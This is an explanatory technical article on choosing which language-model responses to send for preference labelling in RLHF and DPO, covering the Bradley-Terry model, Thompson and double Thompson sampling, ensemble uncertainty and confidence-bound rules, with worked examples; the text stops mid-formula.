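# Thompson sampling and optimism for choosing which language-model responses to compare

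## What has to be decided before two responses are sent for comparison?

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce responses that people prefer. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person or another AI model acting as judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each judgement is called a preference label. Labels cost money, especially when they come from experts, so it matters which two responses the judge compares. A common practice is to choose them at random. The alternative is to use an algorithm that estimates what the existing labels leave uncertain about people's preferences and chooses the next pair to resolve that uncertainty.

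### One round of collection

In the experiments in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), each round started with 32 prompts from a fixed collection. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 candidate responses, a selection rule picked two, and a judge labeled the pair. The algorithm then used the 32 labels to update its reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The language model never changed. Dwaracherla and colleagues got better answers from it by having it write many responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

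Other groups make these choices differently. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of 64 prompts, generates 16 candidates per prompt, and updates both the language model and the reward model after each batch. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the candidates come from 30 open-weight models and the judge is a large language model.

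Before two responses are compared, someone has to decide where the candidates come from and which two go to the judge. Choosing the pair carefully takes computing time but no extra labels, so improving the selection rule is an attractive way to try to reduce the number of labels needed. However, the rule can only choose among responses the model has already written.

### From a label to a reward

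To learn from a label, an algorithm needs an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

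The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a reward gap of 1 it gives 0.73, so the judge picks the better response 73% of the time. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0 and about 95% for a gap of 3. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from the labels.

Training then fits an estimated reward $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward model, to make the observed labels probable. For a pair in which $y^+$ won and $y^-$ lost, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-))$. Surprising labels change the reward model most. If the model scored the winner 1 higher than the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the winner 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the difference in scores is nearly three times as large.

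### From the reward to the policy

The policy $\pi$ is the language model under training, seen as a distribution: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. Training it simply to maximise the estimated reward is risky, because the reward model is accurate only near the responses for which it had labels. The usual remedy, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) take as the starting point of *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model as it was before preference training:

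$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

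This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Take two responses that the reference model writes equally often and whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. The reference probability stays in the formula as a multiplier, so an excellent response that the reference model almost never writes may remain rare even after perfect training. It will also be rare among the candidates when collection begins.

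$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

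$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The weights of the policy are $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of labelled pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$. The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, called the implicit reward, serves as the reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, the implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.14. The predicted probability that the winner is preferred is then only 53%.

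Each DPO training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The change is larger when the implicit rewards rank the loser above the winner. Because DPO does not train a separate reward model, a selection rule based on scores must either use the implicit reward or have a reward model trained for it.

### Offline, periodic and online collection

The formulas leave open which version of the policy writes the candidates. Asghari and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

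In offline collection, the starting model writes all the responses and judges label them before any training happens. The basic DPO recipe works this way, with both responses drawn from the reference model. Periodic collection splits the label budget into large chunks, and the policy trained on the labels so far writes the responses for the next chunk. Asghari and colleagues used chunks of 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, and after each chunk they retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data collected so far. Fully online collection updates both models a little after every batch, so a slightly different policy responds to the next 64 prompts.

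Labels collected offline may describe responses that the trained policy no longer writes. As the policy improves, its typical responses drift away from the labeled data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the responses that now matter. Collecting labels online reduces this problem even when the pairs are random. So when an offline system with random pairs is compared with an online system with chosen pairs, the whole difference can't be attributed to how the pairs were chosen, because online collection also has an effect.

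### Why randomly sampled pairs waste labels

Passive exploration means sampling two responses from the language model and sending them for comparison. In the version Dwaracherla and colleagues describe, the model writes one response and then keeps writing until it produces a second that differs from the first, even if only slightly.

Asghari and colleagues give an example with a prompt that asks whether a remark about the water content of vegetables is negative or positive in sentiment. Among 16 candidates were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label on those two tells the reward model next to nothing about the right answer, because both give the same one. At most it reveals a taste in phrasing. DPO gains little either, since raising the probability of one paraphrase while lowering that of the other should largely cancel. The same 16 candidates included "positive" and "Neutral.", and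 a label on that pair bears on the substance. (The authors picked these as the least and most informative pairs under their uncertainty model, so a typical random pair lies somewhere in between.)

To measure how often language models repeat themselves like this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared numerical representations of the responses' meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. That figure probably overstates the repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both responses answered the same prompt.

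Schaeffer and colleagues also report a count that doesn't depend on a similarity score. Of 750 responses by 15 models to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5% compared time to a river. Two responses drawn at random from that pool would both use the river about 65% of the time. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and one river metaphor can be better than another, so some labels on such pairs would still be useful. Still, repetition is enough of a problem that a selection rule could improve on random draws.

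A pair of responses is useful to compare if the reward model cannot yet predict which one will be preferred but could learn to. Variety alone doesn't make a pair useful. A careful answer and gibberish are very different, but the label is worthless because everyone already knows which will be preferred.

### Telling ignorance from disagreement

That last condition is hard to check. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that a network rates as 50% likely to be called a rabbit and 50% a duck. People may split evenly over the drawing, which is label noise and would remain however many labels were collected. Or they may all agree, and the network has seen too few examples to predict their answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would remove.

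Preference data are noisy. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 annotators about each pair of responses to open-ended prompts, and the annotators often split. A rule that selected pairs only because their predicted preference was near 50% would keep requesting labels for such pairs, and those labels would provide little information.

An ensemble gives a practical way to tell the two apart. It consists of several reward models trained on the labels from different random starting weights. Suppose three of them put the reward gap between two responses at +2, 0 and −2. Their predicted probabilities that the judge prefers the first response are 88%, 50% and 12%, which average to 50%. For another pair, all three put the gap at 0, so the average is again 50%. A single reward model could return 50% for both pairs, but the ensemble also shows how much the predictions vary. They differ widely for the first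 pair, so a label there would be evidence against some of the models. For the second pair, every model predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either response.

Running several full-size reward models would take a lot of compute, so most groups attach several small output networks, or heads, to one shared language model. Asghari and colleagues use 100 heads, which together with the other parts that estimate uncertainty add well under 5% to the number of weights. The heads must not all converge on the same answer where labels are scarce, so *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps each head near its own random starting weights during training.

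Disagreement in an ensemble is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Heads that use the same internal features of one language model can all make the same error, and their low disagreement then understates the uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper inside the reward model as future work.

The more general form is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input $z$ and is written $r(x,y \mid z)$. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible reward function. In the simplest case, an ensemble of $K$ members, $z$ is an integer drawn uniformly from 1 to $K$ that selects a member, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Double Thompson sampling draws $z$ twice and sends the response ranked first under each draw.

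### Whether the compared responses themselves matter

Which pairs to send depends on what the labels are for, as well as on which pairs are uncertain. Bandit theory offers a precise way to describe this. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's result. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies the version that fits preference labels, in which the learner is given a context each round, picks two options, and sees only which one wins. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the options are responses.

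Dudík and colleagues were wary of assuming that a single best option exists, since a population of judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each judge is consistent. The Bradley-Terry model rules such cycles out by giving every response one number. It also makes regret easy to write. If $y_t^*$ is the best response to the prompt $x_t$ of round $t$, and $y_t$ and $y_t'$ are the two that the judge saw, then the regret of that round, as Liu and colleagues write it, is

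$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y_t^*) - \frac{r^*(x_t, y_t) + r^*(x_t, y_t')}{2},$$

and total regret is the sum over all rounds. Say the best response has reward 3. Sending two responses with rewards 3 and 1 costs a regret of 1, and so does sending two with reward 2. The labels are very different, though: the judge will pick the winner of the uneven pair 88% of the time, and the even pair is a coin flip. Regret measures how good the compared responses were and ignores how much the label taught.

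Regret is sometimes the right thing to measure. Liu and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user came for help, so both answers should be good, and low regret is the sensible aim. When a company pays annotators to compare responses, nobody is relying on the answers, so a poor response does no harm if the label is informative. Only the final policy matters. This second aim is called best-arm identification ("arm" is the bandit term for an option).

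The two aims can conflict. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast a trial on seriously ill patients, where every wrong treatment hurts someone, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the product finally sold matters. They prove that, for a finite set of options with numerical payoffs, the lower a learner's guaranteed regret during testing, the larger the error it must risk in its final recommendation. A low-regret learner soon stops trying options that look inferior, so it may not correct a misleading early result. In the long run, testing all options equally gives a better final recommendation.

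Bubeck and colleagues show that the order can reverse with small or moderate budgets. A language model has vastly more possible responses than anyone has labels, so their long-run result is at most a warning here. Comparing two options at a time further reduces the conflict, because one can be the current favourite and the other a challenger. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, prove that a single procedure for finding the best option can serve both aims if the steps after it are tailored to the aim. But the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the number of options, so it is impractical when the options are all the texts a model could write.

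In practice, which rule works best does seem to depend on the aim. Liu and colleagues tested several rules on a summarisation task, with a reward model as judge. Double Thompson sampling, which sends two responses that each have some chance of being the best, gave the highest-quality responses during collection. Rules that chose at least one response for its uncertainty improved the final policy faster.

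Later disputes over which rule is best arise largely because authors have different aims in mind, and some reject both aims. Melikidze and colleagues argue that neither keeping regret low nor reducing uncertainty is the same as producing good training data, and they judge a selection rule by the models they train on the pairs it chose.

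## How does Thompson sampling choose two responses?

Thompson sampling is named after William R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 as a rule for dividing patients between two treatments while doctors were still finding out which one worked better. The learner keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over what might be true given the data so far. In each round it draws one possibility from the posterior, acts as if that possibility were true, and updates the posterior on the result. When the options are responses from a language model, each possibility is a reward function, and the learner chooses the response with the highest reward under that function.

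*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the rule with three options that either succeed or fail. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the best average, would stay with the first and probably never find out whether the third is better. Choosing at random in some rounds helps, but it tests the second option as often as the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best.

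Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each option from the posterior and picks the option with the highest rate. Here it picks the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. These percentages equal the posterior probabilities that each option is the best, because an option is picked exactly when its drawn rate is the highest.

In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a success rate rather than an outcome, and Russo and colleagues warn that the two are commonly confused. With preference labels, the learner draws a reward function, which doesn't include the noise in the judge's labels. If the learner already knows that judges split evenly between two responses, every draw gives both responses the same reward, even though the next label is unpredictable.

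### A duel needs a second draw

Thompson sampling selects one response per draw, but a preference label compares two. The learner could take the runner-up from the same draw, but that response may well be a paraphrase of the winner, with nearly the same score under every plausible reward function. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) instead draw a second time to choose the second response.

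In a duel, if the aim is low regret, a good learner should end up comparing the best option with itself, which adds no regret and yields no information. The algorithm must allow this for the best option without getting stuck comparing a poor option with itself.

Wu and Liu assume a fixed set of $K$ options and an unknown table of probabilities $p_{ij}$ that option $i$ beats option $j$. They don't assume a reward, so preferences may run in cycles. The target is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others in the sense that $p_{ij} > 1/2$. An option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner. In round $t$ the algorithm does the following:

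1. For each pair that has met $n_{ij}$ times, it takes the observed win rate and adds and subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\alpha \log t / n_{ij}}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant above 0.5. It counts how many rivals each option could still beat, judging by the upper bounds, and keeps only the options with the highest count.
2. For every pair it draws a win probability from a Beta distribution with parameters (wins + 1) and (losses + 1). The first choice is the option, among those it kept, that wins the most of these simulated duels. It breaks ties at random.
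3. It makes fresh draws for each rival's chance of beating the first choice, and sets the first choice's chance against itself to 1/2. It skips rivals whose lower bound is above 1/2, since they almost certainly beat the first choice already. The second choice is the option with the highest draw.
4. The judge compares the two, and the algorithm adds the result to its table of wins.

A Beta distribution is a distribution over probabilities, and it narrows as results come in. After 3 wins and 1 loss, draws range widely around 67%. After 300 wins and 100 losses, nearly all draws lie within about four percentage points of 75%. The margin in step 1 is wider than this spread. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the value Wu and Liu used, an option that has won 15 of 20 duels by round 1,000 has a lower bound of 0.33, and one that has won 75 of 100 has a lower bound of 0.56.

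Step 3 compares the first choice with itself when the values sampled for all eligible rivals are below 1/2. This becomes common once the first choice is the true winner.

Wu and Liu give an extreme case to show why step 1 is needed. Option 1 beats each of the others 50.1% of the time. Option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 and beats all the others every time. With ten options, option 2 wins at least eight of its nine simulated duels in nearly every draw, while option 1 typically wins four or five, so without pruning the algorithm would keep choosing option 2 first. Pruning removes option 2 once repeated duels between the two push its upper bound against option 1 below 1/2, which takes several million duels because the gap is so small.

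### What Wu and Liu proved

Provided that no two options are exactly tied, the expected regret after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$R(T) \;\le\; C + \log T \sum_{(i,j)\,:\,i \text{ loses to } j} \left( \frac{1+\epsilon}{D_{ij}} + \frac{4\alpha}{\Delta_{ij}^2} \right).$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance of $p_{ij}$ from 1/2, $D_{ij}$ is the KL divergence between a coin with bias $p_{ij}$ and a fair coin, and $\epsilon$ is any positive constant. The term $C$ is of order $K^2/\epsilon^2$ and does not grow with $T$. Regret here is based on the share of rivals an option beats, since there are no rewards to compare. The sum covers every pair, so the bound grows as $K^2 \log T$.

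The proof fixes the first choice and treats the second as an ordinary bandit problem in which a rival's payoff is its chance of beating the first choice. The first choice is also an option, with a known payoff of 1/2. A worse rival is picked only when its sampled value exceeds 1/2, which happens only about $\log T / D$ times. A better rival is excluded once the lower bound on its chance of winning exceeds 1/2, which takes at most about $4\alpha \log T / \Delta^2$ duels. Wu and Liu also show that a non-winning option is compared with itself only a bounded number of times, however long the process runs.

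When there is a Condorcet winner, the bound improves to $O(K \log T + K^2 \log\log T)$, under the further assumption that each losing option has a single strongest rival. A losing option becomes the first choice only about $K \log T$ times. Within those rounds, the number of times it duels any option other than its strongest rival grows with the logarithm of that count, which produces the $\log\log T$ term.

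The growth rate is good, but the constants are large. With five options where every pair splits 60–40, the main terms of the first bound come to more than 23,000 after 10,000 duels, although regret can't exceed 1 per duel, or 10,000 in total. The bound is uninformative in this example until about 26,000 duels. Wu and Liu think it is loose, and their experiments support this. On five-option problems built from search-engine ranking functions, the algorithm had much lower regret than most earlier methods. Those methods included one that used Thompson sampling for the first option and an upper confidence bound for the second, so the second draw seems to help. Regret also stayed low when feedback arrived late and in batches, as preference labels usually do.

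Ties are more of a concern for language models because the proof excludes them, and a model's candidates often include paraphrases that judges like equally. The algorithm's regret grows with the number of options that share the highest score, because random tie-breaking makes it explore all of them, according to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018). Wu and Liu's improved version breaks ties by estimated regret and tends to settle on one of the top options.

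### The version for language models

A table of wins is useless when the options are texts. One hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and a prompt that comes up once yields one label. The learner has to generalise from the labels on other prompts, so its beliefs must be about a reward function that covers all of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted double Thompson sampling as follows:

1. The language model writes its 100 candidates for the prompt.
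2. The algorithm picks one member of an ensemble of reward models at random. The first response is the candidate that this member scores highest.
3. It picks a member at random again and takes that member's top candidate. If this is the same response as before, it repeats the step.
4. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response uniformly at random from the other candidates.

The table of wins and the count of simulated duels are no longer needed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats all those with lower rewards, so a single score is enough to find the winner. The rule for the second choice changes less than it appears to. Wu and Liu choose the rival with the highest drawn chance of beating the first choice. For a rival $b$ and a first choice $y$, that chance is $\sigma(r(b) - r(y))$, which rises with $r(b)$, so the rival most likely to beat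 the first choice is the top response under the second draw.

This version also drops both pruning steps. That probably makes little difference in practice, because the problem in Wu and Liu's example comes from counting wins, which this version doesn't do, and they report that the pruning in step 1 seldom removed anything in their experiments. But their proof relies heavily on the confidence bounds, so their regret guarantee doesn't apply to this version. A guarantee for this setting would have to depend on how complicated the reward function can be, rather than on the number of possible texts, which is astronomical.

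The last change is a ban on comparing a response with itself, since paying for a label on such a comparison would waste money. The ban also makes the algorithm explore more. Suppose nine of ten ensemble members rank response A first and one ranks B first. If self-comparison were allowed, the algorithm would compare A with B in only 18% of rounds and A with itself in nearly all the others. With the ban, it redraws the second response until it differs from the first, so it compares A with B almost every time. (If the first response is A, 30 draws in a row miss the member that ranks B first about 4% of the time, and the algorithm then picks the second response at random.) Exploration continues even when all members rank the same response first, because the algorithm then compares that response with a random candidate.

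### An example with four responses

Suppose an ensemble has four members and the language model has written four candidates. The members give these scores:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| B | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
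| D | −3.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.00 |

Members 1 and 3 rank B first, and members 2 and 4 rank A first. The first draw is equally likely to give A or B, and each later draw has a 50% chance of giving the other response. All 30 later draws repeat the first response in about one in a billion rounds, so in practice the rule always compares A with B.

With these scores, Thompson sampling never chooses D, although the members' scores for D vary far more than their scores for any other response. Even the two members that score D highest give it 1.0, and they give A 1.8 and 2.0. If the only aim is to find the best of these four responses, D's exact score doesn't matter in itself. If later labels led all four members to rank A first, the random fallback would pair A with B, C or D equally often, and D would get its first comparison.

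A greedy rule that took the two highest averages would also compare A with B here. Unlike the greedy rule, though, Thompson sampling can choose a response with a poor average if one member scores it highest.

### How an ensemble stands in for a posterior

The posterior weights every possible reward function by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the labels. Nobody can compute this for a large neural network. Russo and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as drawing at random from the models that remain statistically plausible, so a finite set of plausible models can approximate the posterior. Drawing from the posterior then means picking one model from the set at random.

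The difficulty is to make the members differ by the right amount, and mainly where labels are scarce. Dwaracherla and colleagues use ten heads on a shared language model that stays fixed. Each head $s$ starts from its own random weights $\theta_s^0$, and training in essence minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_{\theta_s}(x,y^+) - r_{\theta_s}(x,y^-)\big) + \lambda\, \|\theta_s - \theta_s^0\|.$$

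The first term fits the head to the labels, and the second pulls it back toward its starting point with a strength set by $\lambda$. Before any labels arrive, the ten heads are random reward functions that serve as the prior. Training on labels brings the heads closer to agreement on responses like those the judge has seen, but they keep more of their original disagreement on unfamiliar ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues shrink $\lambda$ in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so the random start matters less as labels accumulate.

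Asghari and colleagues get a similar effect in another way. Each of their 100 heads is the sum of two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The second network has to learn a correction to the first, and the labels determine this correction only for responses like those the judge has compared. Elsewhere the random part still shows. (They use these heads to find the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, rather than for Thompson sampling.)

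Some such source of randomness is necessary. A standard alternative is the bootstrap, which fits each member to a random resample of the data. Russo and colleagues warn that on its own it badly underestimates uncertainty early on. If the first three labels all favour longer answers, every resample does too, so the members already agree. Their remedy is to also pull each member toward a random draw from the prior. The heads described above, by contrast, all learn from identical labels and differ only in their random parts, so they may understate the uncertainty that comes from noise in those labels.

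The experimenter chooses how much the heads disagree at the outset. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried three scales for the heads' output and kept the one that performed best for each selection rule. The spread of the ensemble therefore depends partly on tuning, so its size doesn't translate directly into a degree of belief.

Dwaracherla and colleagues checked whether the heads' disagreement reflects real uncertainty by testing predictions of several labels at once. Take again the three heads that put the reward gap at +2, 0 and −2, and a single model that puts it at 0. For one label, the ensemble and the single model both give the first response a 50% chance of winning. But the single model gives the first response a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten times in a row, while the ensemble gives it about 9%, because one head expects the first response to win most of the time. After 40,000 labels,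 Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble and their single reward model predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble predicted labels jointly much better. This is evidence that the heads had captured real uncertainty, at least on prompts like those used in training.

### Too few hypotheses and too few candidates

An ensemble of $S$ members represents only $S$ hypotheses. Ten heads can rank at most ten of 100 candidates first, and the rest can enter a comparison only through the random fallback. If the heads were independent draws from the exact posterior, a response with a 1% chance of being the best under that posterior would have a 10% chance of being ranked first by at least one of ten heads, and a 63% chance with 100 heads. The heads also persist from round to round, whereas true Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw each time, so a hypothesis that no head represents is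 not considered until training happens to move a head toward it.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance improved with ensemble size and levelled off at around ten members, which suggests that more members of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. Ten members may still misrepresent the true uncertainty, because adding more can't correct an error that all of them share. Russo and colleagues point out that the members also influence which data the learner collects, and this feedback can skew the ensemble away from the posterior it is meant to approximate.

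Thompson sampling is also limited to the candidate responses it has to choose from. Liu and colleagues first write their algorithm as a search over every possible text, which is infeasible, so they search among sampled candidates instead. If the model writes an excellent response once in 10,000 attempts, that response has a 1% chance of appearing among 100 candidates and a 0.16% chance among 16.

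Liu and colleagues therefore object to work that keeps the language model fixed while the reward model learns. Their system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), generates candidates with the latest version of the policy. It trains the policy on some labels from the judge and others from a randomly drawn ensemble member, which don't require the judge. They argue that training on the judge's labels alone averages out the disagreement among members, whereas Thompson sampling needs, for each member, candidates which that member would rate highly. They keep the members' labels out of the reward model's training data so that the ensemble doesn't learn from its own predictions. The risk is that an inaccurate member will train the policy to write bad responses until the judge's labels correct it.

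### A different second response for paid annotators

Liu and colleagues give two rules for the second response, one for each aim. For real users, SEA follows the redraw rule above. For paid annotators, it still picks the first by Thompson sampling, but takes as the second the candidate that makes the outcome most uncertain across the ensemble:

$$y' = \arg\max_{b}\; \mathrm{Var}_s\Big[\sigma\big(r_s(x,y) - r_s(x,b)\big)\Big].$$

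The variance is over the ensemble members $s$, and $y$ is the first response. The variance rule is used because ordinary Thompson sampling can be slow to identify the best response. It may keep choosing one that is rated as good with high confidence but isn't the best, and neglect others that could be better. Redrawing already solves part of this problem by ensuring that every comparison includes a different second response. But that response must still be the one some ensemble member rates highest, and the variance rule removes this requirement.

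In the example, the first response is still A or B with equal probability. The variances are:

| First response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | **0.0218** | 0.0006 | 0.0203 |
| B | 0.0218 | – | 0.0116 | **0.0558** |

A's partner is B, by a narrow margin, and B's partner is D, by a wide one. So about half the labels now go to B and D, a pair that the redraw rule would never send for labeling.

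The rule does not pair A with D because all four members predict that A would win, with probabilities from 69% to 99%. The logistic function keeps this disagreement small by compressing large gaps in reward. If the rule used the variance of the reward gap itself, it would rank D above B as A's opponent, with a variance of 4.4 compared with 0.4. The members disagree more about B against D. Members 1 and 3 give B more than a 99% chance of winning, while members 2 and 4 give it roughly 50%. The members that give B the highest rewards also give D the lowest, which widens the disagreement.

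A label on B and D can help to decide between A and B. Suppose that exactly one of the four members is right and that each is equally likely to be. If the judge prefers D, members 1 and 3 are almost certainly wrong, and the probability that A is the best response rises from 50% to 99%. If the judge prefers B, the probability that B is the best rises to 65%. On average, a guess about the best response would be right 74% of the time after this label, but only 64% of the time after a direct comparison of A and B. The rewards of A and B are so close that the judge's choice between them is mostly noise.

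This advantage exists only if the correlation between the members' scores for D and B is real. In a small ensemble, it may be an accident of the random starting weights. With ten heads, the scores of two unrelated responses will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction by chance, and with 100 heads about 0.1. SEA also trains all the heads on the new label instead of reweighting them as this calculation does. That training directly changes their scores for B and D, but changes their scores for A only through the features the responses share.

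## How do confidence bounds and information measures choose instead?

Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and acts on its scores. Other methods use all the members' scores to calculate how uncertain each reward is, then choose the pair with a formula. Most of these methods are deterministic, so the same scores always give the same pair. Some use the uncertainty to favour responses that might be very good, others to find the comparison on which the members disagree most, and a few to decide whether a comparison should be labelled at all.

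### Upper and lower confidence bounds

The simplest approach gives each response a range of plausible rewards. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the average score across the ensemble and $s(x,y)$ is the standard deviation, the upper and lower bounds are

$$\overline{r}(x,y) = \mu(x,y) + \beta\, s(x,y), \qquad \underline{r}(x,y) = \mu(x,y) - \beta\, s(x,y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the width of the range and is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which shares the symbol. An optimistic learner chooses the response with the highest upper bound. This choice is right if the response is as good as hoped; otherwise, the labels will lower its bound and the learner will choose another response.

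For the four responses in the earlier example, the bounds are:

| Response | Average | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 1 | Upper bound, β = 1 | Upper bound, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.86 | 2.14 | 2.28 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 2.51 | 3.21 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | −1.0 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

With $\beta = 1$, B and A have the two highest upper bounds, and double Thompson sampling selects the same pair. D overtakes A once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.6, so with $\beta = 2$ the pair is B and D. The choice of pair therefore depends on how someone tunes $\beta$. No ensemble member scores D above 1.0, yet its upper bound is 3.0. Choosing D could be a sensible hedge if the ensemble is too small to represent every plausible reward function, but otherwise it uses a label on a response that can't be the best.

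The bounds on rewards also give bounds on the chance that one response beats another. Melikidze and colleagues take the most favourable case for $y$ and the least favourable for $y'$, and then the reverse:

$$\overline{p}(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\overline{r}(x,y) - \underline{r}(x,y')\big), \qquad \underline{p}(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\underline{r}(x,y) - \overline{r}(x,y')\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, B's chance of beating A lies between 26% and 66%. This range is reasonable here because the individual members' predictions run from 31% to 65%.

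The formula can also be badly wrong, because it treats the errors in the two rewards as unrelated. Suppose three ensemble members score a response +2, 0 and −2, and give a paraphrase of it the same scores. Every member gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them. But with $\beta = 1$, the bounds on that probability run from 4% to 96%.

Training can also add meaningless variation to the standard deviations. Labels reflect only differences in reward, so a member could raise all its scores by the same amount and fit the labels equally well. To prevent such shifts, Melikidze and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero. The penalty doesn't help when members really do disagree about the quality of paraphrases.

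A more cautious rule, MaxMinLCB, uses lower bounds on the preference probabilities. It finds each response's lowest bound against any opponent and first chooses the response for which this worst case is highest. The second choice is the opponent that produces that worst case. In the example with $\beta = 1$, A's worst case is a 34% chance of beating B. The worst cases for B, C and D are 26%, 8% and under 1%, so the rule selects A and B.

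### The elliptical bonus

Proofs about uncertainty usually assume that the reward is linear, meaning that $r^*(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y) \rangle$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers that describes the prompt and response, such as the output of a language model's last hidden layer, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. A label then depends only on the difference in features, $z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$. After comparisons with differences $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the bonus for a new pair is

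$$b(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,$$

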